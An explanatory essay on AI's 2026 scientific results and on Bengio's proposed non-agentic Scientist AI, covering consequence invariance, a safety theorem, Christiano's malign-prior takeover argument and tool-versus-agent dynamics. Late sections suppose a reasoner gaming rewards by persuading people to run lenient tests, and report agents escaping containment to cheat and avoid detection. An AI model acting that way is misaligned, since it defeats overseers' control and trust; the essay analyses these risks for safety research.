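On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so it made progress on roughly 9%. It fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. Only about a fifth of the results were counterexamples, and most of the rest proved general statements. OpenAI withdrew three of the proofs. A typical result took about three hours of ordinary computing. Almost all the results came from one agent and one prompt, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026).

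So for most of these problems, no one guided the model as it worked. But people had chosen the questions, and mathematicians had usually spent decades making them precise. The model had to get from a stated goal to a proof, which is where planning over thoughts should help most.

The most famous result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros control how regularly the primes are spaced. Mathematicians knew that the relevant zeros lie in a vertical strip between 0 and 1. Under the Riemann hypothesis, they all lie on the centre line, at 1/2. Before October, nobody could exclude them from any strip of fixed width. The model proved that none lies to the right of 7/8 and, by symmetry, none lies to the left of 1/8. This proof took more computing than the standard procedure.

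It was a huge advance, but apparently not because of a new concept. Leech and colleagues rate its originality low. The paper proves a new sieve, a tool for counting numbers without certain factors, but describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. The number theorist Frank Calegari called the theorem a strong intermediate result that nobody had imagined proving without also proving the Riemann hypothesis.

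Another paper proves that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients, whether it has a solution in fractions. The question grew out of one David Hilbert asked in 1900 about solutions in whole numbers, and mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can decide that case. The usual plan for fractions was to find a certain kind of formula that picks out the whole numbers from among them, but nobody could find one. The model's 62-page proof doesn't need that formula. It relies on two other new results from the same release, and four papers in the release cite the theorem about the zeta function. The results had therefore begun to build on one another, which Byrnes had listed as something language models lacked.

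Before this release, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics—at Least Not Yet* argued that AI is good at recombining ideas but had not developed a substantial new conceptual framework for solving a mathematical problem. The zeta function result fits that description. It is harder to establish whether all 372 do, partly because few people have understood them. Nellore, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) started a community project, *oai-math-revised*, to rewrite the manuscripts, which they say can be hard to follow and can lack citations. Missing citations make novelty harder to judge, because readers may mistake an existing idea for a new one.

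The proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself followed in November, with help from Anthropic's Claude, and this time a person was directing the work. Calegari, blogging as Persiflage (2026), describes the mathematician Levent Alpöge in *Initial Thoughts on RH* as unusually good at "sculpting AI" to prove theorems. He doesn't know how much of this is skill and how much is access to better models and more computing power. He looks forward to learning about the proof as mathematicians come to understand it together, and until they do, nobody can list the new concepts in it.

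### An operator with nowhere to rest

On 2 December 2026, Claude settled the invariant subspace problem, which concerns operators. An operator is a rule that moves the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. For example, a rotation of ordinary space moves almost every point but keeps its axis in place. The axis is an invariant subspace because the rotation never moves a point on the axis off it. The problem asks whether every bounded operator on the infinite-dimensional separable complex Hilbert space has an invariant subspace other than the two trivial ones (the whole space and the single point zero).

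*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, an article on the blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras (2026), describes a five-page paper signed by Claude that settles the problem in the negative by constructing an operator with no nontrivial invariant subspace. An internal Anthropic model found the argument, the company's researchers confirmed it, and computer proof checkers accepted a formal version.

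A counterexample can start a new subject or lead to no further work. Abel's series was only an exception to Cauchy's theorem until Seidel traced it to a missing condition. Claude's operator may have a property that deserves its own name, but the paper is only days old, so nobody can know yet how useful that property will be in other mathematics. The short length suggests the construction is simple enough for people to study. As with the primitive sets, the model could reach its goal by computation alone, and Anthropic has not described how much planning that took.

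### A disputed enzyme system

In biology, no proof checker can verify a discovery. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an unknown enzyme system that resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. The agents started with data, tools and a broad task, and decided among themselves what to examine. They planned over thoughts on a large scale, but their actions were mostly limited to searches and calculations.

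CNN's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, called the discovery "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic told The New York Times, in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot read them.

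If both accounts are right, this was a multiple discovery like those Merton counted. People and agents with the same databases and the same interest in CRISPR would be likely to notice the same genes. If people steered the agents, the case is weaker evidence of what the agents could find by themselves.

Either way, the system is not yet a new concept. As of early October, nobody knew what the enzymes do. Saying that the system "resembles CRISPR" places it in a category that biologists already had. They could show that it needs a new one only by finding its function, which will take experiments on living cells.

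Some researchers doubt that current systems would handle that stage well. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, accept that AI can work autonomously in mathematics, where a proof assistant can report an error within seconds. In chemistry, a failed synthesis may take months and still need interpretation. In each success they reviewed, people chose the problem, the data and the test for judging the result. When they asked 12 leading models from four providers for hypotheses, the models tended to suggest similar ones.

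Bisht and colleagues also worry that models trained on published papers will dismiss results that contradict the consensus. Their example is Dan Shechtman, who in 1982 saw a pattern with fivefold symmetry, which crystals were not supposed to have. Colleagues were hostile for years, but the pattern came from a new kind of matter, the quasicrystal. Bisht and colleagues think a statistical model would probably have discarded his result. This is a guess, and a model trained on the literature did depart from the usual approach on problem 1196. But that problem didn't involve a strange measurement that conflicted with an accepted theory.

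### Learning the rules of a game by playing it

ARC-AGI-3 tests part of what an experimenter does by giving players unfamiliar games in which they have to work out even the goal by acting. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported when the games launched in March that people could solve all of them, while the best models scored below 1%.

By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79%, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with one adapted to OpenAI's models.

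This is the clearest sign that language models have become good at active inquiry. A player who doesn't know the goal has to try actions for what they might reveal. The systems choose actions for their effects on a game, so they are planning over something outside their own reasoning, though the game is as isolated from the rest of the world as AlphaZero's chessboard. The 30-point gap between Astra's two scores suggests that a good part of the skill can come from the software around a model.

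The rules a player finds are new only to the player, because the games' designers invented them and checked that people could work them out using ideas most people already have. A high score shows that a system can find a hidden rule by acting, which is necessary for much of science, but the games never require an idea their designers lacked.

### Can a system invent concepts before it can run a laboratory?

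Many researchers expect AI to take on the other parts of science before it invents new concepts. *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes four levels of AI in science. At the first, AI is a specialised tool. At the second, it carries out parts of a project, and at the third, it runs the whole cycle of hypothesis and experiment. The fourth level, which the paper presents as a future prospect, is the first at which AI creates new conceptual frameworks.

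In a single session, GPT-5.4 Pro contributed the central idea of a new method for studying primitive sets. It had no laboratory, research programme or memory of earlier work on the problem. Seventeen years earlier, Adam ran complete cycles of hypothesis and experiment but could not have added a word to its own vocabulary. The new method is a much smaller advance than a framework like quantum theory, but these two systems suggest that inventing concepts and acting independently in the world are separate abilities, and that a developer might be able to build one without much of the other.

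### Would a model without reward training have done it?

Every language model behind the 2026 results was trained with reinforcement learning. No developer has published results on open problems for equally knowledgeable models without that training, so, as with human discoverers, there is no comparison group.

Someone with access to both GPT-5.4 Pro and its base model could start by running each many times on Problem 1196 and counting the proofs. Venhoff and colleagues found that base models already contain many of the moves that reasoning models use, so the base model might succeed occasionally. If it succeeded once in a thousand runs and the trained model in eight out of ten, reward training would have made an already possible discovery far more likely. If the base model never came up with a random chain, training would have supplied more than a better sense of when to use existing moves.

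Outsiders can't run this test, and they lack much of the information needed to interpret the existing results. OpenAI released the prompt and a summary of the model's attempts for only ten of its 372 results. Leech and colleagues object to OpenAI calling these summaries "reasoning traces". OpenAI has also not said what it rewarded the model for in training. A model trained to finish proofs and one trained to pursue months of research might write the same 60-page paper, and readers could not tell from it which model had learned to plan beyond that paper.

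## Can a research assistant make discoveries without goals in the world?

Training a research model by reward may leave it with aims that nobody can see. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to build a research system without such aims. His proposed Scientist AI would be non-agentic, meaning it would output answers or probabilities without trying to bring about particular outcomes in the world.

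### The world model and the inference machine

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide the Scientist AI into two parts. The world model generates theories about what causes what, and gives more weight to theories that are short and fit the data. The inference machine uses those theories to answer questions. For an answer $Y$ to a question $X$, given data $D$, it should output

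$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_{T} P(T \mid D)\,P(Y \mid X, T)$$

where each $T$ is a theory. Suppose a compound kills a species of bacteria. The world model gives 75% to the theory that it attacks the cell wall and 25% to the theory that it attacks the membrane underneath. Someone asks whether bacteria without a wall would survive. The wall theory makes survival 90% likely and the membrane theory makes it 10% likely, so the answer should be 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. With a realistic number of theories, the sum would take too long to calculate, so a neural network would approximate it.

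The inference machine can't use a theory that the world model hasn't generated. Bengio and colleagues would therefore train a network to propose theories, ideally proposing each in proportion to its weight. They compare this to finding every mountain in the world with only an altimeter, and acknowledge that the network could miss the best theory. They would also supply all the theories scientists have already proposed, which guards against overlooking old ideas but doesn't produce new ones.

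Limited computing time might help a research assistant form new concepts. Quantum physics covers large molecules in principle, but the calculations take too long. Bengio and colleagues expect that the world model would come to use approximate chemical theories for large molecules, and biological ones for still larger systems. If so, the time limit would push it toward concepts that make a problem tractable, as genuinely new concepts do.

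Bengio and colleagues think a dangerous agent needs intelligence, ways to act, and goals. They call the Scientist AI non-agentic because, although intelligent, it could act only by outputting probabilities and would have no goals, meaning it would not prefer one outcome to another. A program trained only to estimate who will win a chess game has no goal in this sense, unlike one trained to win. The Scientist AI would also keep no memory between questions, so it could not carry a plan from one to the next.

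People with goals wrote most of the training data, so the developers would relabel a sentence such as "the Earth is flat" as a record that a certain person wrote it at a certain time. The system would have to estimate separately whether the claim is true. This could help with discovery, since a textbook's statement that crystals never have fivefold symmetry would be evidence about what chemists believed, and Shechtman's measurement of fivefold symmetry could still count against the claim.

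Bengio and colleagues would train another network to suggest experiments with high expected information gain. To create each imaginary training case, the system picks a possible experiment, picks a theory according to its weight, and works out what result that theory predicts. From many such cases, the network learns which experiments tend to distinguish between the theories. People would then carry out the experiments.

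### What LawZero has published

Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in 2025 to develop the Scientist AI. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reports that LawZero has received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA to train and test the Scientist AI's main components at scale.

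LawZero's papers on the Scientist AI so far mostly describe its design and the theory behind it. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a generator that proposes hypotheses and arguments, and an estimator that judges how likely they are to be true. Only the estimator has to be neutral. The generator may even produce misleading arguments, as long as the estimator can reject them.

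In a formal safety case that followed in the summer, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) put "any required agency (e.g., for creative thought)" into separate code that people can inspect. They claim that the part that judges ideas can work without agency, but they don't claim the same for creative thought. Their design allows for a generator that sets itself subgoals, which would be planning over thoughts.

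The estimator might struggle with a new concept. According to both papers, it should learn what words mean from their use in many contexts, but nobody has used a new concept yet. This is less of a problem if someone can define the concept in existing words, as with *prime number*. The network might also use a concept internally without being able to state it, as AlphaZero does with chess concepts. In his talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) accepted that the system may withhold knowledge but said it would not lie. This might be enough for safety, but scientists would not learn about a concept the system never expressed.

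### Guessing facts that are already fixed

Byrnes distinguishes between guessing facts that are already fixed and predicting events that the guess may influence. When a system guesses a hidden word in a printed book, its guess can't change the book, so it can improve its score only by guessing better. A forecast that people read, however, can change what happens.

Suppose a system publishes the probability that a bank will fail this month. If it announces 5%, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 5% chance of failing. If it announces 99%, they rush to withdraw and the bank has a 99% chance of failing. Both forecasts are accurate. But if developers score the system by its squared error after the event, the 5% forecast has an expected error of about 0.05 and the 99% forecast about 0.01. Training would therefore favour the forecast that ruins the bank, because it makes the outcome easier to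 predict.

A system trained only on fixed facts never gets such a reward. LawZero calls its version of this idea consequence invariance. Developers fix the dataset before training starts, and they may not choose between versions of the predictor based on what happened after people used them. They may add later events to the dataset for a future system, which will treat those events as ordinary facts. However, the rule covers only training. If customers keep the predictors whose forecasts lead to the best outcomes for them, the market will still select predictors for their consequences.

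Questions about the bank's future still pose a problem, because two different answers would each be correct if announced. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* recommends a "consequence-blind" system, which chooses its prediction as if the prediction had no effects. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues would instead ask the predictor what would happen after each possible announcement. Separate code would then choose between the consistent answers by a rule that people can read. An official could see from the predictor's answers that announcing 99% would cause the failure.

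They define consequence invariance by a symmetry. If swapping some possible futures leaves the past and the starting probabilities unchanged, training has to treat a predictor and its swapped version alike. In one of their examples, a counter moves left or right along a line, partly in response to predictions. If left and right are interchangeable, a predictor that obeys the symmetry can't always steer the counter towards +5, because it would have to steer towards −5 in the same way. It could still steer towards 0, which the swap leaves in place, so the symmetry doesn't rule out all steering.

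The main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one that would add too much risk of a specified harm even with a filter on its answers:

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C \times R$$

If we sort untrained predictors into groups with similar error scores, $R$ is the share of dangerous predictors in the worst group. $C$ is the largest factor by which training can multiply a group's share. If $R$ were one in a trillion and $C$ were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a billion.

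Bengio, Richardson and colleagues expect $R$ to be tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated errors. In their illustration, a predictor has to wrongly approve 100 harmful chatbot messages to each of 100 users. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error and the errors are independent, the share of predictors that make all 10,000 errors is 10<sup>−20,000</sup>. But a hidden goal would cause many errors at once, so they would not be independent. The theorem does not assume independence, but it does not yet give an actual probability because nobody can calculate $C$ or $R$ directly.

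### Answers that people or programs act on

A predictor without goals can still give a dangerous answer. If someone asks which steps are most likely to cure a disease, the correct answer may include one that harms people, because nothing in the question excludes harm. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues accept that asking for plans could bring back some of the risks of an agent. Fornasiere and colleagues would let users ask only about facts, not about what an expert would do in their position. This restricts science less than it may seem to, since a biologist can still ask how a compound kills bacteria. But knowing how something kills can also help someone who wants to cause harm.

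It is also easy to turn a predictor into an agent. Suppose a program estimates the probability of winning from any chess position. A few lines of code can make it play chess by trying every legal move, estimating the probability of winning after each, and playing the move with the highest estimate. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that someone could also turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do next and then doing it.

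In such a system, the goal is in the added code, where people can read it. That is an advantage over a goal hidden inside a neural network, but the program may still choose a bad plan because the predictor overrated it. Suppose the predictor wrongly rates one bad plan in a thousand as excellent. A person who asks about a single plan probably won't encounter this error. A program that picks the highest-rated of 10,000 plans will have about ten such plans among its options, and may well pick one. So a predictor that is accurate enough to advise people may not be accurate enough to control an agent.

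The safety case does not cover agents built around the predictor. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) confirms this limit but describes agentic extensions as a current direction of research.

### Leaving the system out of its own picture

One way to stop a predictor from steering events is to keep it from considering its own influence. In 2019 Byrnes proposed an AI with no concept of itself. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues similarly suggested asking the system about an imaginary world in which it does not exist or its answers have no effect.

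A research assistant that can't consider the effects of its own advice would sometimes reason badly. Suppose it recommends a chemical to several laboratories, and orders for the chemical triple. It would have to explain the increase some other way, and it might then build further theories on that mistake.

An imaginary world can also contradict the data. The probability of $Y$ given $X$ is

$$P(Y \mid X) = \frac{P(X \text{ and } Y)}{P(X)}$$

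If the data rule out $X$, the conditional probability given $X$ becomes zero divided by zero, and any answer satisfies the equation. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues worry that a hidden aim could then determine the answer, so they would reject contradictory questions.

The 2026 design handles this better because the predictor treats its published answers as events with causes and effects. It can predict these effects, but its training never rewards it for them. This suits research, because an assistant's suggestions help determine what data researchers collect next.

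It may also be hard to keep a capable system ignorant of itself. Researchers at LawZero disturbed the internal activity of language models while the models processed one sentence, then asked them which sentence it was. The models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy.

### Planners inside a hypothesis

Solomonoff's learner considers every program, and some programs contain planners. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that these planners might take over the learner's predictions. His argument is known as the argument that Solomonoff's prior is malign, where the prior is the weight each program has before any data arrive.

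The argument starts with a short program that simulates a universe with simple laws. Intelligent beings evolve there and realise that learners elsewhere may be using the program's output to make predictions. To influence those learners, they first make the output match the learners' data, so that the learners give the program more weight. They then change the output when an important decision depends on the next prediction.

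An honest program has to specify the laws of our universe and where in it to find the data. The beings' program only has to specify their universe and where to read the output, because the beings can work out which data to imitate. Their program might be shorter. If it is 10 bits shorter, it starts with 1,024 times the weight of the honest program. More data would not reduce this advantage as long as both programs make the same predictions, because Bayes' rule would multiply both weights by the same amount.

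Solomonoff's bound on errors limits how many forecasts can be badly wrong, but not how much harm each one can do. A planner could therefore stay within the bound and still save its errors for the decisions that matter most.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues reply that a theory with a hidden agenda needs extra bits, and that 10 extra bits would reduce its weight by a factor of 1,024. This works if someone adds an agenda to an honest theory, but it does not answer Christiano, whose planners come from a different program that might be shorter to begin with. Their stronger reply is that the Scientist AI would have limited computing power, so planning a takeover would leave less for making accurate predictions. Simulating a whole universe to predict a laboratory result would take far too much computing power.

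Training might still create a planner inside the network if planning over thoughts helps to produce good theories. This is a less exotic version of the worry, because such a planner would not need a universe of its own. The safety theorem covers planners that make the network depart from the ideal Bayesian answer, but it defines danger relative to that answer, so it would give no protection if the prior itself were malign. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues therefore have to assume that the prior is neutral.

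### Why tools might lose to agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that even if tools that only give answers are safer, people will turn them into agents, because agents are more useful. One reason is speed. If a chemical test takes an hour and a person takes a day to approve the next one, an autonomous laboratory can run 25 tests in the time a supervised one needs for one test and its approval. The advantage shrinks when experiments are slow. If each test takes a day, the autonomous laboratory runs only two tests for each supervised one.

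Gwern also argued that agents will be more intelligent than tools because they can choose their data, their experiments and their next calculations, whereas a tool has to use what it receives. The theory of experiments supports part of this, but a fixed formula can often choose experiments well, and choosing calculations only involves planning what to think next. So these advantages do not require goals in the world. Speed is a better reason than intelligence to take people out of the laboratory.

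Bengio, Cohen and colleagues agree that competition favours agents. They think only global coordination can solve this, and hope it will be easier if non-agentic systems provide many of the same benefits.

### A search for a new antibiotic mechanism

LawZero (2025) named drug discovery as one of the uses when it announced a grant from the Gates Foundation. Three kinds of research assistant could take part, and they differ in how much they plan.

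| Design | What it plans | What it could discover | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure predictor | Nothing; people choose the questions and experiments | Explanations that its fixed search can reach | People act on a wrong or harmful answer |
| Reasoner | Only its own thoughts | Proofs, and new explanations of existing data | It starts planning for effects on graders, computers or readers |
| Autonomous experimenter | Its thoughts and its laboratory work | Mechanisms that take a long series of experiments to find | It takes a harmful step before anyone checks it |

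In an invented example, a compound from soil kills a dangerous species of bacteria by gluing two of the cell's proteins, A and B, into clumps that stop the cell from dividing. Nobody knows that it works this way. The bacteria can live without either protein. A laboratory has grown thousands of strains that each lack one gene, and only the strain without A and the strain without B survive the compound.

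A familiar explanation among biologists is that the compound may need both A and B to get into the cell, since bacteria can become resistant by losing a protein that lets a drug in. A pure predictor might give this theory 80% and the glue theory 20%. If people ask which experiment would help, it can suggest measuring how much of the compound is inside cells that lack A. The entry theory predicts very little and the glue theory predicts a lot, so a clear result would provide about 0.72 bits of information. Repeating the survival test would provide none, because both theories predict the same result.

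If the predictor's search never produced the glue theory, the entry theory might have nearly all the weight, and no experiment would seem worth doing. A biologist would have to measure the compound anyway, out of suspicion or curiosity. Even with two equally good theories, the Scientist AI would not look for an experiment to decide between them unless somebody asked. Fornasiere and colleagues say it would average over both. In this design, people decide when to look further and whether to trust the answer.

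A **reasoner** could start from the same data and ask only how losing a harmless protein could save a cell. The protein must do damage when the compound is present. Losing either A or B prevents the damage, so the damage may require both. If a database shows that both proteins are deep inside the cell, where they are unlikely to let anything in, the reasoner can drop the entry theory and ask what the compound might do to A and B together. That leads to the glue theory, and a person can then run the same test.

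The reasoner planned a series of thoughts without needing any goal in the laboratory. "Killing by gluing" would be a useful new concept if it explained other compounds, because it would group them and predict that bacteria can resist each one by losing either of two proteins. But the reasoner depended on the survival data, and if nobody had grown those strains, it could only have asked someone to grow them.

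Whether the reasoner's planning would stay inside its computation depends partly on training, and the evidence from current reasoning models is mixed. As a precaution based on Byrnes's distinction, developers could train it on old drugs whose mechanisms biologists already know, with the answers hidden. Nothing it wrote could change how those drugs work. If developers instead rewarded it whenever a laboratory later confirmed its proposals, it could earn more reward by making safe guesses or persuading people to run lenient tests.

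An **autonomous experimenter** could grow the missing strains itself. It could attach glowing labels to A and B, check that the labels did not disturb them, and watch the clumps form under a microscope. It would learn nothing about the compound until the labels worked, so it would have to plan several steps ahead. *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (Rowstron and Chadha, 2026) describes such systems, which form hypotheses, run experiments in automated laboratories and use the results to start again. When the crucial data do not exist yet, such a system has the best chance of finding a mechanism.

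A system that valued only information could also do more damage. A common way to find out how an antibiotic works is to expose bacteria to low doses, let resistant mutants take over, and sequence their genes. Here, many of the mutants would probably have lost A or B, which would be very informative, but the laboratory would also have bred a strain of a dangerous species that the new drug can't kill. The system would have a strong reason to run this experiment. The other two designs might suggest it too, but a person could refuse or use a harmless relative of the species instead.

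An autonomous experimenter may also break rules that its developers thought were clear. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio describes incidents in 2026 in which AI agents escaped containment to cheat on assigned tasks and tried to avoid detection. Such an agent has more ways to cause harm with access to a laboratory than with access only to a computer.

A laboratory could get some of the speed without the autonomy. The reasoner could write a list of 100 tests, a person could check the whole list in a day, and a robot could carry it out without choosing anything. But nobody could change the plan until the robot had finished, even if the third result made the other 97 tests pointless.
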